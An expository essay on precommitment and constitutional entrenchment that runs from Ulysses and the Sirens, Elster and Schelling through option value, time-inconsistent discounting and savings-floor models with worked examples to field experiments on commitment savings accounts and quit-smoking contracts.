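# Precommitment and constitutional entrenchment as ways to protect future choice

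## What does it mean to bind oneself in advance?

Precommitment, or self-binding, means acting now to remove a later option, or make it less attractive, so that a person is more likely to carry out a present plan. A shopper does it by leaving her money at home. States do something similar when they put a right in their constitution so that an ordinary majority cannot repeal it. Economists, philosophers and constitutional lawyers study the practice, and many of them start from the story of Ulysses (Homer's Odysseus) and the Sirens.

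In LibreTexts' *Book XII* of the *Odyssey*, the goddess Circe warns Ulysses about the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He must stop his crew's ears with wax, but he may listen himself if the men first tie him to the mast. In the prose translation on the Perseus Digital Library, Ulysses explains the prophecy to his men, asks for a bond he cannot break, and tells them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. When the song begins, he longs to hear more and signals with a frown for the men to free him. Two of them add rope while the rest row harder. Once the ship is out of hearing, they untie him.

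Ulysses gave up the use of his limbs and the command of his ship for as long as the song lasted. In return, he heard the song and still got home. If he had put wax in his ears he would have missed the song, and if his hands had been free he would have died. He also ran a risk that the story leaves out. If the ship had drifted towards a rock, his men would have taken any signal from him as a plea to join the Sirens.

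Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay drawn from a lecture at Oxford, asks graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The man at the mast holds the same rank as the man who earlier ordered them to tie him there. Spinoza, in a passage that opens the constitutional chapter of Jon Elster's book *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), notes that Ulysses thanked his comrades afterwards, a detail missing from Homer's episode. The economist Thomas Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, was less sure that thanks settle anything. He described Captain Ahab, held down by sailors and begging them not to let the blacksmith cauterize his stump. If Ahab recovered, thanked everyone, and then learned that his other leg needed the same treatment, Schelling asked, would he take back his thanks for fear that they would burn him again? Schelling found no way to weigh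 the hour of agony against the years of life, and concluded that in backing the Ahab who wants to live he was simply taking sides. Siding with the earlier Ulysses is easy because the Sirens' song kills, but most bindings require taking sides on weaker grounds.

### Elster's conditions

Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, gave the subject its modern form in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Rothwell (2025), in *Ulysses Rebound*, a philosophy dissertation on constitutional precommitment, points out that the book offers conditions which any definition must respect, and no definition proper. With t1 for the moment of binding and t2 for the later moment of action, they are these:

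1. The person carries out a decision at t1 in order to raise the probability of carrying out another decision at t2.
2. If the act at t1 changes the options available at t2, the new set of options must not include the whole of the old set.
3. The act must set up "some causal process in the external world".
4. The act at t1 must meet less resistance than the decision at t2 would have met without it.
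5. Binding is something a person does, and not something a person omits to do.

The requirement of purpose excludes luck. A smoker who forgets her cigarettes at home goes without, but she has not bound herself. The rule about options excludes ordinary saving, because the saver keeps all her earlier options and gains new ones. Rothwell at first reads this rule strictly, as requiring that the unwanted act become impossible. But the wording she quotes is weaker, and so is an example of Elster's that she later highlights, in which a smoker tells his friends that he is quitting. He can still smoke, but no longer without sarcastic comments, and for Elster that is enough. On this reading, people can also bind themselves by making an option less attractive, though less tightly than by removing it.

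The condition about resistance explains why Ulysses gives his order before the Sirens start singing. It also rules out some plans that sound sensible. For example, a smoker who takes up hard exercise to build the willpower to quit may need the same willpower to exercise.

Most of the controversy concerns the outside process, which separates binding from a resolution. Elster calls resolutions "decisions to decide". They sometimes work, but a person who has failed five times has good evidence that the sixth attempt will fail too, and it would be odd to rely on the same weak will that caused the problem. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, argues that if rational agents can reliably resolve on a course and follow it through, using resources to penalize or eliminate the alternatives may be needlessly roundabout. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because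 Elster is writing about people who know they are weak, while Andreou is writing about what rationality makes possible. *Ulysses' will* treats external constraints as a proper form of self-control but not of willpower.

### Ways of binding

Elster's chapter *Ulysses Revisited* (2000) lists ways people restrict their own options: removing them, making them harder or more expensive to choose, delaying access to them, or avoiding learning about them. Schelling's *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice* (1984) gives everyday examples and adds another method, handing the decision to someone else.

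The simplest way to bind oneself is to remove an option, for example by keeping no liquor in the house or asking for a hotel room without a television. This works as long as the option is hard to replace, which liquor usually is not. Another way is to leave the option available but attach a penalty. In Schelling's example, a smoker owes $100 to a political candidate he despises for every cigarette he smokes without giving twenty-four hours' notice. The notice period adds a delay, which is a third method. In his 1982 lecture, Schelling found the same method in law, where a bill needs two readings and some offices issue marriage licences only in the daytime. Delay helps only if the mood passes before the wait ends. A fourth method is to avoid exposure to the temptation, as Ulysses' crew did by making themselves unable to hear the Sirens' song.

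One way to bind oneself is to hand the decision to someone else, as when a person gives a friend his car keys. But he can ask for them back, and the law will usually support him. Schelling observes that nobody can make a legally binding promise to himself, because the person to whom a promise is owed can always cancel it. In America a weight-loss resort may not hold a guest who asks to leave, even if he came in order to be held, but the army can hold a recruit who enlisted for the discipline, because it has its own interest in keeping him. Handing over a decision therefore binds most strongly when the other party has its own reason to enforce it. A vow to do twenty push-ups before breakfast fails because nobody else cares whether it is kept.

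The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whom Rothwell quotes, doubts that the friend with the keys fits Elster's conditions. Unlike a mechanism, the friend will decide for himself at midnight whether to return the keys, and the drinker cannot control that decision in advance. He might return them if the drinker's child has fallen ill, for example. Rothwell replies that the whole point was to give up control. Each is partly right, because a friend is worse than a lock at sticking to the plan but better at noticing an emergency. The same is true of the judges and officials on whom states rely.

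### Entrenchment

Entrenchment means making a rule or institution harder to change than ordinary laws or decisions. In a passage reproduced in *Ulysses Unbound*, Spinoza explains it through the story of Ulysses. He treats the fundamental laws as the king's permanent decrees, so ministers obey the king when they refuse an order that breaks those laws. He adds that kings usually instruct their judges to do justice without regard even to the king. Modern states have several devices for entrenchment, which differ most in who can undo them.

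| Device | How it obstructs change | Who can undo it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Supermajority amendment | Change needs more than a simple majority. In the United States it normally takes two thirds of each house of Congress and then three quarters of the states. | The same bodies, once a large enough coalition agrees |
| Delay or double vote | Parliament must pass the same text twice. In Sweden a general election falls between the votes. | A majority that survives the election |
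| Unamendable clause | No majority may touch the rule. Germany's Basic Law shields human dignity and the democratic and federal character of the state in this way. | Nobody acting under the amendment rules; only a new constitution |
| Judicial review | Courts refuse to apply laws that conflict with the constitution. | Judges, by overruling themselves; politicians, by amending the constitution or, over time, by appointing different judges |
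| Independent agency | Officials with protected terms make a decision that ministers would otherwise make, such as setting interest rates. | Usually the legislature, by ordinary statute; for the European Central Bank, which rests on a treaty, the member states together |
| Treaty with exit terms | The state owes the conduct to other states, and leaving takes notice: three months under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, normally two years for the European Union. | The state alone, by giving notice and waiting |

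Political institutions use the everyday methods of precommitment at a larger scale. An unamendable clause removes an option, a supermajority rule requires more votes to choose it, an exit clause imposes a delay, and delegation to courts and agencies gives someone else control of the decision. Schelling's point about promises to oneself also applies. A legislature that passes an ordinary statute against raising a tax is making a promise to itself, which the next simple majority can undo. Most entrenchment works by giving the power to undo the commitment to somebody else, whether a wider coalition, a later parliament or judges. An agency created by ordinary statute is a weaker constraint than it looks, because the legislature it constrains can abolish it. Such an agency is protected by the time and public conflict that abolishing it would involve.

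### Three reasons to bind

One reason people bind themselves is to guard against their own weakness. *Ulysses Revisited* divides this weakness into passion, change of preferences and time inconsistency. Time inconsistency means preferring one plan in advance and another when the moment comes, without having learned anything new. Schelling uses the example of a hotel room to distinguish self-binding from ordinary foresight. A traveller who expects to want the late film normally asks for a room with a television, but a traveller with a problem of self-command asks for a room without one because he expects to want the film. He would pay extra to have the set disconnected.

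Another reason to bind oneself is to change what a rival expects. Schelling argues that a person who limits his own freedom gains influence over the choices of others, which is why a promise is worth something to the person who makes it. The stock example is a general who burns the bridges behind his army. His will may be strong, and retreat might later be sensible, but the enemy now expects him to fight and may leave him alone. Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, separates this strategic precommitment from the non-strategic kind. Strategic binding has to be visible, because a rival who doesn't know the bridge is burned won't be deterred. Ulysses' rope was non-strategic and would have saved him even if nobody outside the ship had heard of it.

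People also impose constraints to control what others will decide later. The historian Jens Arup Seip told Elster that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) considered this too stark but closer to the truth than his own earlier view of constitutions. He noted that Ulysses had himself tied up but also put wax in the rowers' ears.

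A single rule can serve all of these purposes. Defenders of an independent central bank may argue that ministers will be tempted to cut interest rates before an election, that firms and unions set prices and wages according to the inflation they expect, or that a future government will hold the wrong views about money. Evidence of the temptation supports independence as a remedy for weakness, but it is no reason to overrule a later government that disagrees after careful thought. One can defend a binding against weakness by the consent of the person bound, and a strategic binding by its benefit to that person, but binding other people needs a different justification.

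### Options on paper and effective choice

Counting options is a poor way to tell whether a binding has reduced anyone's freedom. Effective choice means the outcomes an agent could really bring about later, as opposed to the options formally left open. Being tied to the mast left Ulysses with fewer options but let him hear the Sirens and survive. Adding an option can also reduce effective choice. Schelling imagines a marriage licence with a box that lets the couple give up the right to divorce forever. The box adds an option on paper, but a fiancé or a family can then insist on it, and Schelling asks who could believe that the choice was voluntary.

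A binding can also outlast the reason for it. Schelling's reformed smoker, who has arranged a penalty for every cigarette he smokes, may learn that he is terminally ill or that someone has invented harmless tobacco. By binding himself, he has lost what economists call option value, the value of keeping a decision open because one may learn something before having to make it. The self that does the binding may also be the less wise one. If the law enforced private vows, Mr. Hyde could oblige Dr. Jekyll to keep a supply of the drink that turns him into Hyde. A government that entrenches its own policies in its last months of office is open to the same suspicion. The question about any such binding is whether it leaves the people it binds with more effective choice later or only lets today's decision-makers rule tomorrow's.

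## When does giving up an option now leave more choice later?

Giving up an option never benefits a person who will want the same things tomorrow as today and will still make the decision herself, because she can ignore any option she dislikes. The case for binding herself therefore depends on showing that her preferences will change or that she will lose control of the decision, and that this would harm her more than losing the flexibility would.

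### Why an extra option should never hurt

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, formalized this baseline. He studied a person who chooses a set of options now and picks one item from it later. She has a preference for flexibility if she finds every set at least as good as any smaller set inside it. Kreps also allowed two sets combined to be strictly better than either one alone. For example, a diner might have to book a restaurant a week ahead. If she knew she would want fish, a restaurant that served only fish would suit her as well as one that served fish and steak. Since she doesn't know, she prefers the restaurant that serves both to one that serves only fish or only steak.

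To value a menu, she takes the best dish on it for each mood she might be in, and averages over the moods:

value of menu M = E[ max u(x, s) ],

where u(x, s) is how much she would enjoy dish x in mood s, the maximum runs over the dishes on M, and E is the average over moods. A longer menu can raise the maximum in some moods and cannot lower it in any. Kreps proved that anyone with a preference for flexibility can be described in this way, as Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) note in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*.

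### What waiting is worth

The same reasoning applies to irreversible decisions. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop wild land whose value is uncertain. They showed that a planner who expects to learn more should hold off on some projects that look worthwhile based on current expected values.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dam is worth 100 if a planner builds it now and 90 if she builds it in a year. Leaving the valley wild is worth either 180 or nothing, with even odds, and she will know which in a year. If she had to decide now, she would build the dam, because the wild valley's expected value is only 90. But if she waits, she can keep the valley if it proves valuable and build the dam if it doesn't, which has an expected value of 0.5 × 180 + 0.5 × 90 = 135. Without the news, waiting would be worth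 90 whichever she chose, so the news adds 45 and the delay loses 10.

That 45 is an option value, which environmental economists call quasi-option value when the step being delayed is irreversible. According to an OECD chapter, it exists only where uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn are all present. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) spelled out a further assumption in Arrow and Fisher's argument, which they called "independent learning", that information arrives with time whatever the planner does. If she could learn the valley's value only by building something in it, waiting would teach her nothing and the case for holding back would weaken.

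Like building the dam, making a binding commitment is hard to undo and prevents a person from acting on later news. But some commitments forbid irreversible acts. For example, a planner who can't trust herself to wait needs a law that bans building in the valley for a year. The law takes away her option to build now, but it preserves the valley and lets her decide later.

### Time inconsistency

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz imagined someone spreading a fixed stock of consumption over her life, with no uncertainty. She chooses the plan that seems best to her today. Strotz concluded that she might not trust herself to follow it, because if she were free to reconsider, she would in general abandon the plan even if everything turned out as she expected.

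The trouble comes from how she discounts the future. Strotz distinguished two reasons why a pleasure may count for more or less. One is its calendar date: he might value champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and that reason stays the same as the day approaches. The other is its distance from the present, which shrinks every day. Strotz proved that if distance matters, she will keep to her plan only if each extra day of delay cuts the weight of a payoff by the same proportion, so that a payoff t days away has weight k^t for some constant k. He called this the harmony case.

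A person who halves the weight of a payoff for each day of delay gives tomorrow a weight of 1/2 and the day after a weight of 1/4, so tomorrow counts twice as much. When tomorrow comes, the weights are 1 and 1/2, which is the same ratio, so she has no reason to change her plan. Another person gives full weight to the present and half weight to every later day. Today she weighs tomorrow and the day after equally, but tomorrow she will weigh them two to one and change her plan. This is time inconsistency, and economists call her pattern of weights quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Shefrin (2025), in a chapter on how economists model changing preferences, notes that time inconsistency also occurs with risk, when people plan which gambles they will accept and change their minds as events unfold.

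Strotz supposed that most people are born with a tendency to overvalue the near future. He noticed that people usually make resolutions that take effect next month, and that the United States Army offered volunteers a furlough starting on the day they enlisted. The furlough appealed to people who wanted the army's discipline but wanted it to start later.

Strotz called a person who fails to notice this tendency in herself a spendthrift. A person who notices it can either precommit or use what he called consistent planning. She then discards every plan she knows she will abandon and chooses the best of the rest, as if she had no authority over her future self. Strotz thought precommitment was the better strategy when the future was certain. He took his own academic salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest. He thought people would precommit more often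 if they knew their future tastes and opportunities. Since they don't, they will also pay to keep options open.

Time inconsistency changes the value of a menu. One set of preferences now makes the choice and another judges it:

value of menu M = u_today(the item on M that u_tomorrow ranks highest).

Adding an item to a menu can lower its value to today's self, because tomorrow's self may choose that item even if today's self considers it the worst one.

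### A temptation in numbers

Suppose that a person counts future pleasure and harm at half their size, and that indulging tomorrow would bring her 6 units of pleasure that day and 10 units of harm the day after. Today she values indulging at 0.5 × (6 − 10) = −2, because both the pleasure and the harm are in the future. Tomorrow she will halve only the harm, so she will value indulging at 6 − 5 = +1 and do it. Consistent planning cannot help her, because the only plan she will follow is to indulge. Removing the option today would leave her with 0 instead of −2, so she should be willing to give up anything worth up to 2 to her today to remove it.

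So far there is nothing to learn, and binding costs her nothing. Now suppose there is a chance r that indulging will be the right thing to do, because on that day it gives her 20 and still costs 10. In that case it is worth 0.5 × (20 − 10) = +5 from today's point of view. She will know tomorrow which case she is in, but today she does not. If she stays free she will indulge in both cases, and her position is worth

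5r − 2(1 − r) = 7r − 2.

With the option gone, it is worth 0 in both cases, so binding is better only if 7r is less than 2, which means r is below 2/7, or about 0.29. The discount of one half applies to both cases, so it doesn't change the threshold. Without it, a gain of 10 in the rare case and a loss of 4 in the ordinary one give a threshold of 4/14, which is also 2/7. So binding can be a mistake even for someone who is certain to give in to temptation, if giving in is right about three times in ten.

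She does better if she can attach a fine to the option instead of removing it. Suppose she arranges a fine of 2, payable tomorrow if she indulges. In the ordinary case, indulging then looks like 6 − 5 − 2 = −1, so she resists. In the rare case it looks like 20 − 5 − 2 = +13, so she indulges and pays the fine. This arrangement is worth r × 0.5 × (20 − 10 − 2) = 4r to her now, which is always better than the lock's 0 and better than complete freedom if r is below two thirds. The fine works because the ordinary temptation is much weaker than the rare good reason in this example, so a small fine deters only the first. If the two had felt almost equally urgent, a fine could not reliably have deterred one without the other.

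Kreps's theory did not cover such a person, since she sometimes prefers fewer options. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extended it to people who want flexibility in some contingencies and commitment in others. They showed that such a person acts as if she had coherent beliefs about the preferences she might have later, and that this set of future preferences can be inferred almost uniquely from her choices among menus. In one version of their result, each possible future self has a positive or negative weight, so a menu is better for containing options that a positively weighted self would enjoy and worse for containing options that tempt a negatively weighted one.

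### Why a minimum rule can beat both freedom and a fixed plan

Most decisions about money or policy offer many levels to choose from, so a binding commitment can remove some levels and leave the rest. Amador and colleagues worked out which ones a saver should remove. She has a fixed sum to divide between present and later spending. Beforehand, she wants to maximise θU(c) + W(k), where c is present spending, k is saving, and U and W measure how much she values each. The number θ measures how pressing her present needs are, and only she observes it, when the time comes to choose. At that point she will instead maximise θU(c) + βW(k), where β is less than 1 and is lower the more the present tempts her. She can rule out any ways of dividing the sum beforehand, but she cannot write a rule that depends on θ, because nobody else can check it.

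The best commitment would be a fixed plan if the person's future needs (θ) were certain, and no commitment at all if they had no present bias (β = 1). Between these extremes, "Commitment vs. Flexibility" shows that the best commitment always includes a minimum level of savings, as long as needs have some upper limit.

In their model, a tempted saver with need θ chooses exactly as an untempted saver with need θ/β would. If β is 0.8 and needs range from 0.5 to 1.5, a tempted saver whose need is 1.0 spends like an untempted saver whose need is 1.25. Some untempted savers do have that need, so to an observer her spending could be legitimate. But a tempted saver whose need is above 1.2 spends like an untempted saver whose need is above 1.5, which is outside the range. No possible need would justify her spending, so a rule that prevents it gives up nothing of value.

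The best floor binds somewhat earlier than that. Amador and colleagues showed that it should allow the spending that would be right for the average need among the savers it constrains. If needs are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5, the floor starts to bind at a need of 1.0, because a tempted saver there spends as if her need were 1.25, the average of all needs between 1.0 and 1.5. If U and W are also logarithms, a common assumption, and she has 100 to divide, she must save at least 44.4. The table gives her spending under each arrangement.

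| Need on the day | Best spending, judged in advance | Spending if free | Spending with the floor | Spending under a fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.3 | 38.5 | 38.5 | 50 |
| 1.0 | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.6 | 50 |
| 1.2 | 54.5 | 60.0 | 55.6 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 55.6 | 50 |

Under the savings floor, almost nobody saves exactly the ideal amount. The floor allows some overspending when needs are small and forces slightly too much saving when they are very large. Averaged over all needs, though, it comes closer to the ideal than complete freedom or a fixed plan. The shortfall is about 1.7 times as large under complete freedom as under the floor, and about three times as large under the fixed plan.

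The floor rises as temptation grows. When β is 0.5 in the same example, the floor binds at every level of need, so the best commitment is the fixed plan. Amador and colleagues add that a saver could impose the right floor on herself by putting part of her money into an account she cannot touch until later.

Two conditions limit the result. First, Amador and colleagues proved that a floor alone is the best binding if, and only if, F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ) never falls as θ rises towards the point where the floor binds. Here F(θ) is the probability that need is θ or less, and f is the density of needs. The condition fails when high needs become rare very quickly, and then it helps to forbid a middle band of spending as well. Savers who would have chosen something in the band must move to one of its ends, and if most of them are near the lower end, more will cut their spending than raise it. With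 β at 0.8 the condition is easy to meet, since it fails only where the density falls by more than about 6 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in need.

The upper limit on needs matters more. If there is no largest possible need, a real emergency may justify any level of spending. Amador and colleagues give the example of the Pareto distribution, in which extreme cases are rare but never negligible. When its tail is fat enough, it is best not to bind at all. With β at 0.8, this happens when the tail exponent is below 5. A household can probably put an upper limit on its urgent needs. Wars and epidemics make it less clear that a state can, and designers of a spending cap who share that doubt have reason to include an exception.

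An exception needs someone to check that the emergency is real. Halac and Yared's *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification* studies a principal who can pay to verify what a better-informed agent knows, when the agent is biased towards higher actions, such as more spending. If checking is cheap enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The agent chooses freely below the threshold, and above it may ask for a check and then receive whatever the facts justify. When checking costs more, the principal may do better to require it only for actions in the middle of the range. Similarly, if a doctor could certify the rare day on which indulging is right, the person with the fine could lock the option away on all other days and lose only the doctor's fee.

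### Losing the power to choose

A person whose preferences never change may still need to bind herself if she could lose the ability to decide at all. Some options would prevent her from ever choosing again, a possibility the baseline left out. Strotz raised the case of a man who sells himself into bondage for an immediate pleasure, and compared it with the question of whether "a body politic should be permitted to vote itself into a dictatorship". A state can also lose the power to choose through a coup, an honest mistake, or a race with rivals that leaves it no real alternative.

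In this illustration, keeping the power to choose is worth 100 and losing it is worth nothing. A state with no lock has a 0.3 probability of losing it, so its position is worth 70. A hard lock, meaning a rule that nobody can change, cuts the risk to 0.1. But there is a 0.2 probability that the lock will turn out to be mistaken, because circumstances change or the drafters misjudged them, and living with a mistaken lock lowers the value of the state's position by 50. The state could instead adopt a lock that it can amend by a slow and demanding procedure. The risk is then 0.15, because people who want to seize power can use the procedure too. But a mistake lowers the value by only 15, because the state has to live with the rule only until it corrects it.

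| Arrangement | Chance of losing the power to choose | Expected cost of a mistaken lock | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lock | 0.30 | none | 0.70 × 100 = 70 |
| Hard lock | 0.10 | 0.2 × 50 = 10 | 0.90 × (100 − 10) = 81 |
| Amendable lock | 0.15 | 0.2 × 15 = 3 | 0.85 × (100 − 3) = 82.45 |

The calculation includes the harm from a bad rule only where the state has kept its power, because a state that has lost everything has nothing more to lose.

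Both locks are much better than freedom. The hard lock is better as long as the chance that it is mistaken, q, stays below about 0.44, where 0.9 × (100 − 50q) = 70. A rule can therefore be wrong two times in five and still be worth having if the danger it guards against is this large. The amendable lock is better than freedom even if it is certain to be mistaken, because 0.85 × 85 = 72.25, which is more than 70.

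The choice between the two locks is much closer. The amendable lock leads by only 1.45, and that lead disappears if the amendment procedure raises the risk of losing power from 0.15 to about 0.165. The hard lock is also better if the drafters put the chance of a mistake below about 0.155. An argument for amendable rules over permanent ones therefore depends on estimates that nobody can make this precisely. In this example, the argument for having some lock rather than none is far less sensitive to those estimates.

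This result depends on the size of the danger, however. Suppose the unbound risk is only 0.05 and the hard lock cuts it to 0.02. The lock removes more than half of the risk, but staying free is worth 95 and the lock is worth only 0.98 × 90 = 88.2. The break-even error rate drops to about 0.06, and very few rules about an uncertain future are that reliable.

### The general condition

Write V for the worth of keeping the power to choose, p for the chance of losing it without the lock, p′ for the chance of losing it with the lock, q for the chance that the lock is mistaken, and m for the cost if it is. Binding pays when

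(p − p′) × V > (1 − p′) × q × m.

The left side is the danger the lock removes, multiplied by what was at stake. The right side is the expected loss from living with a wrong rule. For the hard lock, the left side is 20 and the right side is 9 when the danger is large, but they are 3 and 9.8 when it is small. The temptation example has the same structure. Its lock prevents a loss of 4 in ordinary cases and forbids a gain of 10 in rare ones, so it is worthwhile when 4 × (1 − r) is greater than 10r.

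Giving up an option leaves more effective choice later when the danger is large, the lock removes much of it, and mistakes are either rare or easy to correct. A lock that removes little danger is therefore a poor choice, even if the people who adopt it sincerely want to protect the future. Locks usually carry some risk of mistakes because, as Halac and Yared point out in their work on fiscal rules, a constitution cannot spell out the right policy for every shock.

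The possibility of amendment matters more the longer a rule is meant to last. Without a lock, a risk of 0.05 per decade adds up to about 0.23 over fifty years, while the lock's risk of 0.02 per decade adds up to about 0.10. If the chance that the lock is a mistake stayed at 0.2 for the whole period, the hard lock would be worth about 81 and freedom about 77. But rules go out of date. If each decade brings a fresh 0.2 chance that the lock becomes mistaken, the chance of this happening within fifty years is about 0.67, and the lock is worth only about 60. Drafters who point out that small dangers accumulate should also count the accumulating errors.

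### Who judges the value

Each number in the condition is someone's judgment, and the people concerned may disagree about any of them. The savings model uses a person's judgment before temptation to decide how to restrain that person once tempted. Amador and colleagues observe that their results require only a disagreement, whatever its source, and they apply the model to parents who want their child to spend more time at school than the child wants to.

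They also apply it to what they call a fiscal constitution. The government knows better than the citizens how valuable public services are at a given moment, but it weighs them more heavily than the citizens do, by a factor of 1/β. The best constitution then always caps public spending. They assume that the extra weight is a bias. But a government whose voters had come to want more public services would make exactly the same choices, and an outsider could not tell the two apart from the budget. Under the same mathematics, the best constitution would also cap spending by a majority that had simply changed its mind.

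Strotz had already found this difficulty within a single life. Economists usually hold that a person's own choices should settle what is good for her, a principle they call consumer sovereignty. Strotz argued that the principle has no meaning for choices over time, because "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". He compared the person to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls the income of an estate and one brother dies each year, the eldest first. The eldest may tie up the money in an irrevocable trust, or spend heavily on his favourites before he dies. An outsider who wants to respect the family's wishes cannot tell which brother to listen to.

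As a practical rule, Strotz would allow people to precommit if the binding began a couple of years later. He trusted a person to divide resources between distant dates because none of those dates would tempt her. In the 1950s, for example, Mr. Smith could judge the relative claims of the Mr. Smith of 1960 and the Mr. Smith of 1970 as well as anyone. Strotz worried about bindings that begin at once and benefit the binder immediately at the expense of later years. The person facing temptation passes this test because, on any day before the temptation, she gives equal weight to the pleasure of 6 and the cost of 10, so indulging looks good to her only on the day itself.

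*Ulysses' will* proposes another standard, maximising expected utility over all of a person's temporal selves. In the temptation example, today's self values indulging at −2 and tomorrow's self values it at +1. The self of the day after, who suffers the consequences and has only the memory of the pleasure, values it at −10, or at −4 if the memory counts in full. The total is negative either way, so this standard also favours binding. But someone has to decide how much each self counts, and that falls to the earliest self, who writes the rule.

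Neither standard settles disagreements between different people so easily. Suppose a later generation accepts every number in the hard lock example except the chance that the lock is mistaken, which they put at 0.5 instead of 0.2. For them the lock is worth 0.9 × (100 − 25) = 67.5, so they would rather have had the 70 that came with freedom. Strotz's rule does not help, because the drafters of a constitution may have no immediate benefit in view and still be wrong about what later people will need.

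The drafters also decide what counts as losing the power to choose. If they mean a dictatorship, a conquest or a disaster, later generations will probably agree that these are losses. If they include any future in which their successors adopt policies the drafters dislike, their estimate of the danger will be high and the condition will favor binding their successors, even though the successors would have had more effective choice without the lock.

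## How well do people's own attempts to bind themselves work?

Binding oneself is worthwhile only when the danger it removes outweighs the likely harm from a mistake. A person has to judge both in advance, along with how strong the binding must be to hold her. Since the early 2000s, economists have tested these judgments by offering real bindings to randomly chosen people and comparing them with similar people who received no offer.

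### Locked savings and a bet on quitting smoking

*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports an experiment with a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. The researchers surveyed 1,777 current and former clients and assigned about half of them to be offered a new savings account. The holder chose a date or a target sum and could not withdraw money until she reached it, except for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one. A quarter of the clients received only a visit urging them to save in their existing accounts, and the remaining quarter received nothing.

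Of the 710 clients offered the locked account, 202 (28 per cent) accepted. After a year, average savings among everyone offered the account, including those who declined, had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in the group that heard nothing, a gain of roughly 80 per cent on what they had held before. Some of that gain may have come from the visit. Compared with clients who received only a visit, the average gain was 288 pesos, which could be due to chance. But clients offered the account were 5.6 percentage points more likely than the visited ones to have increased their savings at all, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

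A minority of the account holders did most of the saving. Half the accounts still held only the 100-peso minimum opening deposit, and six of the 62 clients who had chosen a target sum reached it within the year. But when 110 accounts with a target date matured, the holders of 109 left the money in, so some clients liked the arrangement.

They may have liked it for reasons other than weak will. *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*, Innovations for Poverty Action's summary of the same project, reports that married women with little bargaining power at home spent 1,457 pesos more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances when they were offered an account of their own. A lock can help a wife whose husband asks for her savings, even if she is never tempted to spend them herself.

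The same bank later offered smokers a harsher contract, designed and tested by Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*. Smokers who signed opened an account with at least 50 pesos, and most could hand further deposits to a collector who visited every week. After six months they took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got all their money back, and the bank gave the deposits of those who failed to charity. Only 83 of the 781 smokers offered the contract signed it, or 11 per cent. On average they deposited about 550 pesos, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in that time. Two thirds failed the test and lost their deposits.

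Even so, the offer seems to have helped. The researchers gave a surprise test after a year, when nobody had money at stake. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than those who had not, depending on how the researchers counted people they could not test. Few smokers in the comparison group quit, so this was an increase of more than a third.

The contract itself probably did not cause the whole difference in quit rates. In the largest round of the trial, 49 of the 515 smokers offered the contract signed it. If everyone who missed the test at twelve months counts as a smoker, 11.5 per cent of the 515 had quit, against 8.5 per cent of the comparison group. But only about nine of the quitters had signed. They make up less than two per cent of the 515, so even if none of them would have quit without the contract, they cannot account for the whole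 three-point gap. The rest came from chance or from smokers who turned the contract down and tried to quit anyway, a possibility that Giné and colleagues raise. They also disclose that two of them held positions at stickK.com, a company that offers commitment contracts online.

### Bindings that are too weak

The locked savings account required nothing of its holder after the first deposit. *When Commitment Fails* (John 2018) tested one that required regular deposits. The sample was 913 people in low-income areas near two branches of another Mindanao bank. Marketers helped them draw up a savings plan for a coming expense, such as school fees or house repairs, and offered them a free ordinary account. They then offered half the sample a contract that made the plan binding. The client had to make a fixed deposit every week or fortnight, and if she fell three deposits behind, the bank closed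 the account and gave a penalty to charity. The client chose the size of the penalty, with a minimum of 150 or 250 pesos depending on her goal. A quarter of the sample was offered an account with locked withdrawals instead, and the last quarter received no further offer.

Among people offered the instalment contract, 27 per cent accepted, compared with 42 per cent of those offered the locked account. By the date of their planned expense, people in the instalment group had saved an average of 429 pesos more than the comparison group, and people in the locked-account group 148 pesos more. Yet 55 per cent of those who signed the instalment contract defaulted and paid penalties of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. More than half of the defaults came immediately after the account opened, so most defaulters had saved little to offset the penalty.

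Bad luck does not explain this pattern well. If illness or lost work had caused the defaults, they would have been spread more evenly over the savings period, but most clients either stopped right after the opening deposit or completed the plan. The contract also let clients leave without penalty after a medical emergency, a death in the family, a natural disaster or a move, but nobody did. Four in five clients had chosen the smallest penalty the bank allowed, and John concludes that many had chosen penalties too small to keep them saving.

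Her explanation is that people only partly understand their own weakness, and the earlier temptation example shows how that can hurt them. The person in that example counts 10 units of later harm at half their size, so on the day indulging looks worth 6 − 5 = 1, and only a fine larger than 1 will stop her. Suppose she expects to count the harm at 0.55 of its size. She then expects indulging to look worth only 6 − 5.5 = 0.5, and sets a fine of 0.6. When the day comes, indulging looks worth 6 − 5 − 0.6 = 0.4, so she indulges and pays a fine she would not have owed without the contract.

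Anyone who sets the smallest fine that she thinks will work will set it too low if she is even slightly too optimistic. A small fine looks sensible because an emergency might force her to pay it. If she were more optimistic still, and believed she would count the harm at more than 0.6 of its size, she would expect to resist unaided and would set no fine. In John's model, the people most at risk are therefore those who know they need help but underestimate how much. A higher minimum penalty protects them if it is large enough to work or if it deters them from signing. Otherwise it only makes default more expensive.

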